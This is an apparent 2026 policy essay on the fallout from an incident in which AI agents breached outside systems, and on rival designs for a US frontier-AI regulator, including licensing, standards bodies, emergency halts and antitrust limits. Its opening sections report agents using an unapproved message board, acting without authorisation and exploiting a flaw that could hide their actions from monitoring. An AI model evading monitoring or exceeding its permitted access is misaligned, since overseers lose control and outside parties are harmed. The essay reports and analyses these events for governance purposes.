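OpenAI published its technical report six weeks after the breach, including the missed alarms, which were embarrassing. It also let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used the unapproved message board. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where its report notes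 otherwise.

However, OpenAI chose which period counted as part of the incident. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, gives it as 7 to 13 July in a blog post on the investigation. That period starts after the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, and the investigators studied the models' behaviour, not the managers' response. The public mostly has to rely on OpenAI's own account of the decisions that let the tests continue.

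METR has asked for much more access in future. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists running the models involved, reading complete records, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. Interviews would be most useful for judging supervision, because records of a model's actions can't show why a person ignored an alarm.

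In October METR and Redwood published a separate pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards in its products, but that the reviewers hadn't verified this. The review shows why outside access is worth having, but also how easily the work can stop before anyone checks the repairs.

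### Shared contractors and software

Developers rely on some of the same outside specialists, including Irregular, a security company that tests AI models for several of them. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described other incidents involving Irregular and Britain's AI Security Institute as separate from the Hugging Face breach. A shared contractor can become a common point of failure. If it mistakenly connects a test to the real internet, it may repeat the mistake for every client, and each client may assume that the contractor has checked.

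California's new register of AI auditors might not cover this work. Any standard for dangerous tests should apply to whoever runs them, and a contractor that finds a fault in one client's test should have to warn its other clients.

Shared software creates a similar risk. One of the flaws that OpenAI's agents found in September was in Brotli, a data compression tool used across the internet. Other developers may well have the same flaw in their test environments, so one company's incident report can also help its competitors protect themselves.

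### The FTC and Australian inquiries

The FTC is running the main federal inquiry in the United States, and confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating the industry. In mid-October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). By 4 November it had announced no legal action against either company.

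*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR. This could give officials evidence that METR saw but didn't publish. But developers may be less willing to admit outside evaluators if whatever the evaluators learn could end up with a law enforcement agency.

Australia's inquiry has produced more so far. The committee that questioned Kwon sent its first recommendations to the prime minister in a letter on 12 October. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports an accusation that the government had vetted the letter. On 10 November the government said it would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation and report incidents promptly, and that a new regulator would enforce this. The committee's final report followed later that month with 46 recommendations, but none of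 this is law yet.

Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) describes a recommendation that regulators be barred from using information from certain compulsory incident reports to penalise the company that made them, although they could still investigate independently. The aim is to keep fear of punishment from discouraging candour, as with the American nuclear industry's confidential peer reviews. The protection seems reasonable for a prompt and complete report, but a company that waits a month shouldn't get it.

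### How many incidents did nobody find?

The known cases are a small and probably unrepresentative sample. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and few of those cases are public in any detail. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the Medicare breach might never have become known if OpenAI hadn't reported it.

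A company that searches harder will find more incidents, so the totals can't show which developer has the weakest controls. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government website. That is reassuring if the search was good, but the public has only the company's own account to rely on.

An outside team could estimate what share of incidents a developer misses by searching a random sample of the records the developer searched. Suppose the team found 20 incidents in the sample, and the developer had already found 15 of them. The developer would then seem to be missing about a quarter of the incidents that a competent search can find. Both searches would miss incidents that left no trace in the records.

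## Which body should set the standard, and which should be able to stop a release?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to stop risky work and when to resume it. Most of that year's proposals for a federal AI regulator would let someone outside the companies make them stop. The proposals differ on who writes the safety standard, who runs the tests, and whether a developer needs permission before a release or may go ahead unless an official objects.

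### Licensing proposals before 2026

In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new federal agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards.

Two months later, Markus Anderljung and colleagues described in *Frontier AI Regulation* what a licence might depend on. A developer would assess a model's dangers before release, let outsiders examine it, base the release decision on the results and keep monitoring the model afterwards. A licence could cover only release, or training as well. Some of Anderljung's co-authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The group thought licensing might be excessive for the models of the time but could become justified as the risks grew.

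In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an independent body to license developers of advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had objected to licensing that June. They argued that it would concentrate the industry further and would fail because cheaper training would let more people evade it. The second argument has been weak for the best models, which cost more to train than ever, but evasion is a serious problem for licensing models a year or two behind them.

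Congress didn't act on the senators' plan, and Altman changed his mind. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI.

Hawley and Blumenthal tried again that autumn with a bill that would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to the Energy Department for testing. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department would also draw up a plan for a permanent regulator. Officials could learn how to test models before Congress decided how much power officials should have, but this would be a slow way to deal with a dangerous model that appeared in the meantime.

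### The designs of 2026

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published the best-known industry proposal on 14 July 2026. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he calls for a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private regulator of US stockbrokers. Industry would provide most of its funding, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

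The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored highly enough would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily share these models for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Developers would help write the early tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so companies couldn't train their models on the questions.

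Hassabis doesn't say who would decide whether the voluntary stage had worked. A board that depends on developers' money might never declare the tests ready, so Congress would do better to set an end date for that stage in advance.

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement. Accounts differ on who would supervise the body. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations) discusses a body that reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) writes that it would report to a Treasury official. The SEC has supervised private regulators since the 1930s but has no particular expertise in biological weapons or hacking.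 A Treasury official would lack both the supervisory experience and the technical expertise unless the department hired people who had them.

Thomas (2026) proposes a more detailed version of the FINRA model in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Congress would create a new agency and require every large developer to join the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing safety association. The Forum would write rules, and the agency would have the final say over them. Small updates, such as a new version of a test, could take effect immediately, but the agency could suspend them. The Forum could fine a developer or suspend its model, and the agency could sue if the Forum failed to act.

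Thomas argues that compulsory membership would stop developers from cutting safety work to keep up with competitors. This is the strongest reason to prefer his plan to voluntary commitments, since Anthropic gave competition as its reason for abandoning its promise to pause. The plan's weakness is its small membership. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, whereas Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen, each with a seat on the board. If twelve companies shared the costs equally, each would provide about 8% of the budget, and the staff would know which of these funders a strict rule would upset.

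Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would give more of the work to government. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for a legal power to block dangerous releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that this went far beyond anything Washington was then seriously considering. The company's accompanying framework (Anthropic, 2026) proposed that developers test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish their findings and "answer to a government agency". Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

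The draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress in October is more cautious about the power to block a release. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model.

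This would give Anthropic considerable protection against another order like the one that took Fable 5 offline in June. A judge is a sensible check on officials who act in haste or out of spite. But "imminent" is a hard test to meet for an unreleased model, which could make it much easier to build a biological weapon even if nobody is known to be about to build one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill.

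OpenAI's position is less clear. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the company has published its own blueprint for federal legislation, and that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman recently called for standards to keep people in control of AI. Altman has therefore moved partly back towards his 2023 position, but asking for standards doesn't commit a company to accepting a regulator that can block a release.

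Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the government to write the standards and examine developers itself. Under the proposal in ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, developers still write safety frameworks, but a regulator sets minimum standards for those frameworks. The regulator can raise the standards as research improves but can't let the level of protection fall. This would fill the main gap in California's and New York's laws, which hold a company to its own framework however weak it is.

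Federal examiners would check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private verifiers could eventually help with the first check, once the regulator had certified that enough competent ones existed. In the final phase, each developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another, with all fees passing through a public fund. A large difference between the two verifiers' reports would trigger a review. The government would always judge for itself whether frameworks are good enough, and would keep doing some of the examinations so that its staff stayed skilled.

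In an emergency, a senior official could halt a model's development, internal use or release for 72 hours. The order would then lapse unless the government had asked a court to extend it. Officials could act at once, which Anthropic's draft wouldn't allow, but they would soon have to produce evidence. By contrast, no court ruled on the order against Fable 5.

| Design | Who writes the standard | Who tests or checks | Who can stop a release |
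|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Industry-funded standards body | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nobody at first; later, a model must pass before US deployment |
| Treasury-backed plan | A FINRA-style body | The same body | Not publicly settled |
| Thomas | Frontier Model Forum, with a new agency's approval | The Forum or outside auditors | The Forum; the agency could also sue |
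| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers, in safety plans that the law requires | Developers and registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| ARI | Federal regulator | Government examiners, later with accredited verifiers | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal government | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary |
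| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, whose approval every covered release needs |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standard | Independent verification organisations | Federal government |

The last three rows are bills or draft bills. ARI's design divides the work best for a risk that officials can't yet measure well. Developers contribute what they know, the public body decides what is good enough, and a court can quickly correct a mistake. But this design would need the most government staff, and CAISI, the federal testing centre, has little money to hire them.

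### The bills in Congress

As of early December, Congress hasn't passed any of these proposals. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, is the oldest of the three in the table. Obernolte's office says the bill's requirements, including incident reports and independent audits, increase with the size of the developer. The July text, published by Trahan's office as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same threshold for catastrophic risk as California's law.

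According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December. Instead, Trahan published an outline of a stronger version that Obernolte hasn't joined.

Two more proposals appeared in the first days of December. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. The act would create a full licensing system. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft, not yet a formal bill.

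Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models improved and require meaningful human oversight of AI systems that do AI research. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. But most of these measures would start only after 18 months, while the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. For more than a year, officials could therefore halt a model without a finished standard to judge it by. The Fable 5 order was hard to assess for the same reason.

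A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. The Homeland Security Department could order a shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. The bill might not have covered that breach. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that the bill applies to systems offered to third parties and to incidents outside structured testing, while the breach began in a test of an unreleased model.

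Senators have worked on other versions. In September, negotiators were considering a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework under which NIST, the federal standards agency, would write the safety standards and independent auditors would check that developers met them before release (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). Cantwell could chair the committee from January.

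At the far end of the range, Representative Pramila Jayapal wants to require every AI company to have a charter, as national banks do. Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A vote in Congress would give these decisions democratic authority, but members would be poorly equipped to judge a company's safety work, and every applicant would have a strong reason to donate to their campaigns.

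All current bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will then have 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats. Democrats would still need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives, if every Democrat voted in favour.

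Members also haven't agreed on the main ideas or on whether federal law should override state law, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in several areas but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

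### Five questions for a standards body

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept that a body like FINRA could work but raise five problems with it. (Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser.)

The first requirement is independence, because companies that pay for their own evaluation may influence it, as bond issuers influenced credit ratings. Nguyen and colleagues would split the work into three separately funded parts. Funding for writing the safety specifications would come only from outside the industry. AI companies would fund shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would do the evaluations.

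The split would help, but "no dollar generated by an AI company" is too strict a rule for funding the specifications. Read literally, it would exclude even a compulsory levy on developers, leaving only charities and general government revenue. Such a levy, set by law and collected by a public body, would remove most of the companies' influence, because no company could threaten to stop paying.

Their second concern is secrecy. A body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies, and some of its findings would be dangerous to publish. They suggest publishing overall ratings, giving detailed findings only to the developer, and classifying the most sensitive information about capabilities. This seems better than the White House framework, which officials haven't published.

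The third problem is legitimacy. European and Asian governments may not trust a body funded by American companies, and the public may want it to consider more than the risks that worry companies and intelligence agencies. Nguyen and his colleagues would address this by reserving seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. But a body that also has to assess jobs, privacy and inequality might give catastrophic risks less attention, so it would need separate staff and money for each issue.

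The fourth concerns access and talent. If a company can shut an evaluator out, the evaluator sees only what the company chooses to show. Multiyear contracts could make a developer's funding depend on giving evaluators access, including access to models it uses only internally. A legal duty would be firmer, because a company can decline to sign the next contract.

Nobody yet knows how to measure the safety of a frontier model reliably. The article recommends certifying a developer's testing and monitoring, rather than certifying a model based on one set of test results. This is good advice for routine supervision, because a developer may change a model after the test. It is less helpful for a release decision, when officials need to assess a particular model.

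### Who controls the regulator?

Gadinis writes that the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. A president could fire an AI regulator for blocking a favoured company's model, or for refusing to block a critic's. Supervision by the SEC would not prevent this, because the president can remove its commissioners too.

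Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, would copy the way international accounting standards developed. In 1973 accounting bodies founded a committee in London to write the standards. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules until the committee became more independent. In 2001 a new board took over, with full-time members who gave up their ties to accounting firms. Securities regulators gained a veto over appointments in 2009, but not over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards. For AI, a similar board would write the requirements and trained auditors would check whether developers met them.

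The history supports his argument for a standard-setter outside the White House, but it also shows how much the accountants needed public authorities. They made their committee independent because they wanted something from the SEC, and companies have to follow the standards because governments require it. An accounting board cannot stop a company from selling a dangerous product. Even if a fully independent body set the AI standard, someone in government would have to enforce it.

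Courts can limit some political interference. Under ARI's plan and Anthropic's draft bill, a president who wanted to block a company's model as punishment would need evidence that convinced a judge. Neither gives an obvious remedy if the president tells officials to do nothing about a dangerous model. A licensing law like the MONITOR Act protects slightly better against inaction, because a model stays off the market until somebody approves it. Officials who obey the president could still approve everything, though. State attorneys general would be a more useful second line of defence because the president can't fire them, which is a good reason to let states keep stronger laws.

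### Protection for incumbents

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has accused established AI companies of wanting regulation to protect them from rivals. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, makes the same charge against Amodei and compares his plan to letting drug companies design an approval process so expensive that no cheap generic drug could pass it.

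Thomas replies that a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing power, so the cost of complying with a safety rule would hardly keep anyone out. He is right about the cost for companies at the frontier, but a rule can hurt rivals in other ways. A thirty-day review hurts a company with one new model more than a company with several products to sell in the meantime, and a board of incumbents could choose tests that suit their own models.

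Thresholds reduce the problem. Anthropic's framework covers a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly research spending exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). ARI's proposal would cover any company that has trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. Most start-ups would fall outside both. The charge of self-interest is therefore much more convincing against a standards body that incumbents run than against a public regulator with high thresholds. Even when the charge is true, the rule may still be good, since a company can profit from a rule that the public needs.

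### Is a new regulator necessary?

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, calls Amodei's proposal "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences in the United States. He argues that models would wait in long queues for approval, and that the United States would fall behind China because China wouldn't adopt the same limits (Fortune, 2026).

Reviews could back up, especially if the regulator has a small staff, and licensing makes this worse because developers must wait for approval before releasing a model. A fixed deadline, after which a developer could release the model unless the regulator had formally objected, would remove most of this risk. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so the number of reviews should also be manageable.

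Chinese companies already need official acceptance before they open most public chatbots, which weakens the argument about China. Sacks could correctly reply that China mostly checks political content and does little testing for catastrophic risks, so an American review for those risks could place a burden on American developers that Chinese developers don't face. A delay of up to 30 days seems worth it if the review finds serious faults, but a process with no time limit could do lasting damage to American companies.

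Another argument against a regulator is that courts can already punish companies whose products cause harm. Thomas answers that some harms would be irreversible, and that a company could not pay claims larger than its total worth. Liability is still useful for smaller accidents, and none of the serious proposals would abolish it. ARI goes further and would give developers no legal protection for passing an examination.

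### Open-weight and Chinese models

Hassabis would apply his tests to any frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not the developer publishes the weights. Once the weights are published, other companies can run the model on their own computers, and nobody can reliably recall it. ARI's 72-hour order and the Kill Switch Act both depend on somebody controlling the running system, so a regulator's only good opportunity to act on an open-weight model is before publication.

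An American regulator could require testing before an American developer published a model's weights. It has much less power over a Chinese developer that publishes them from China. It could forbid US cloud companies to host the untested model and US businesses to use it, but it couldn't stop a criminal from downloading a copy. The ban would still have some value, because large businesses generally obey the law, and a developer that wants American customers would have a reason to submit its model for testing.

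How well a law covers foreign open models depends heavily on how it defines a frontier model. An American official can't easily check how much computing power a Chinese company used in training, but anyone who has the weights can measure what the model can do. Hassabis's benchmark test would therefore work better for these models than ARI's compute threshold, which ARI itself wants the regulator to replace in time with a measure of capability. Revenue thresholds are the least suitable. The Kill Switch Act covers a company that offers a system to others only if it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, and a developer that gives its model away may earn very little from it.

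Uncontrolled models also affect how strict a regulator should be with the others. If a Chinese model that anyone can download already has a certain hacking ability, blocking an American model with the same ability protects few people. A regulator should ask how much a release adds to what attackers can already get. Strong controls would still be justified for models well ahead of the open ones, because delaying their release gives hospitals and banks time to repair their software.

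### Can a private body make binding rules?

American courts have long been suspicious of laws that give private companies power over their competitors. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal and the representatives of more than half its miners agree on maximum working hours that bound everybody else. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". Congress then passed a version in which industry boards proposed prices and a federal commission could approve or change them, and the Court upheld it in 1940.

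The Court applied a similar distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telephone companies to subsidise services for rural areas, schools and poor households. A private non-profit company, whose board includes industry representatives, estimates how much money the fund will need. The challengers said the FCC had handed its power to tax to this company. The Court disagreed by six votes to three, because the company only gave advice and the FCC made the final decision.

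*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) is the closest case to a blocked AI release. FINRA wanted to use a fast procedure to expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the expulsion. A federal appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA from doing so. It reasoned that the firm was likely to win its argument about private power, because expulsion could destroy the firm before any public official had considered the case. The court let the rest of FINRA's proceeding continue and did not finally decide whether FINRA's structure was lawful.

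Hassabis's plan raises no such problem while it is voluntary. Once a model must pass the body's tests before deployment, the body would decide who may sell AI in the United States. A federal agency would have to approve the tests and be able to overturn a result. His phrase "federally overseen" allows this but doesn't guarantee it. The same goes for the Treasury-backed plan, whoever supervises the body.

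Thomas designed his plan with this doctrine in mind, so his agency makes the final decisions on rules and penalties. But his industry body could also suspend a model. If the suspension took effect before the agency reviewed it, the developer could cite *Alpine* against it, particularly if a long suspension threatened the whole company. It would be safer for the Forum to recommend an emergency suspension and for an agency official to order it the same day.

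ARI's plan, the SAFE AI Act and Anthropic's draft bill carry much less risk on this point, because officials or judges make the binding decisions and private verifiers supply evidence. The MONITOR Act should be safe too, as long as the regulator does more than automatically approve the verifier's report. Gadinis's standards board would need a public authority to adopt its standards, much as the SEC recognises American accounting standards while keeping the power to write its own.

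### When competitors agree on safety

Antitrust law creates a second limit, because a company can use a safety standard to harm a competitor. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a safety code for boilers. Hydrolevel had developed a new device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the dominant manufacturer sat on the society's committee for that part of the code. He helped draft a question to the committee, and its chairman wrote a reply implying that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe. The manufacturer's sales staff then showed the reply to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable, although the society had not approved the scheme or gained from it.

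An AI standards body could face the same kind of claim if one developer's employee helped interpret a test that a rival's model then failed. Thomas's plan is the most exposed to such claims, because developers would lend staff to the committees that write audit rules. The body could reduce this risk by keeping developers' employees out of decisions about their competitors, publishing its reasons and letting outsiders hear appeals. The funding split that Nguyen and colleagues recommend would also help.

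States can sometimes protect private decision-makers from antitrust law, but *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) limits this. Practising dentists held six of the board's eight seats. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists, who charged less than dentists, to stop whitening teeth. It claimed immunity as a state agency, but the Supreme Court refused because the board's controlling members were active in the market it regulated and the state did not actively supervise them. The Court said that an official with no stake in the market must review the substance of a decision and be able to veto or change it.

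That rule would apply directly to a state AI board run by developers. California avoided most of the risk by giving a state agency the power to approve verifiers and leaving companies an advisory role. That immunity belongs to the states, so a federal body would need an act of Congress to protect it. Congress should still copy the test, because a supervisor that can reject a private AI standard but never reads it gives competitors and the public very little protection.

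The hardest antitrust question concerns an agreement to slow down. Amodei has asked for an antitrust waiver so that developers can coordinate the pace of their work. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that the law might prevent such a pause. Competitors who agree to delay better products are limiting what customers can buy, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' claim that keeping buildings safe required its members not to bid against one another on price.

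A reliable antitrust waiver would have to come from Congress. The Justice Department could promise not to sue, but that wouldn't stop states or private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence, but stretching that defence to cover a general slowdown in AI would invite a lawsuit.

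In July, Adam Schiff and the Republican senator Jim Banks took a smaller first step by introducing a bill that would let AI companies share information about security threats, with safeguards against anti-competitive behaviour, according to Schiff's office (2026). Sharing a warning about an attack is much easier to justify than agreeing on when to release a model, because it doesn't keep anything off the market.

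If Congress did allow developers to coordinate a slowdown, it should require a public official to approve each agreement, publish the reasons and set an end date. The companies should also have to keep prices and customers out of the discussions. Hassabis's proposal would need such a waiver, since his standards body could coordinate a slowdown among its members. The SAFE AI Act would largely avoid the problem because CAISI could order each developer to limit how fast its models improved, and companies that separately obey a government order haven't made an agreement with one another.
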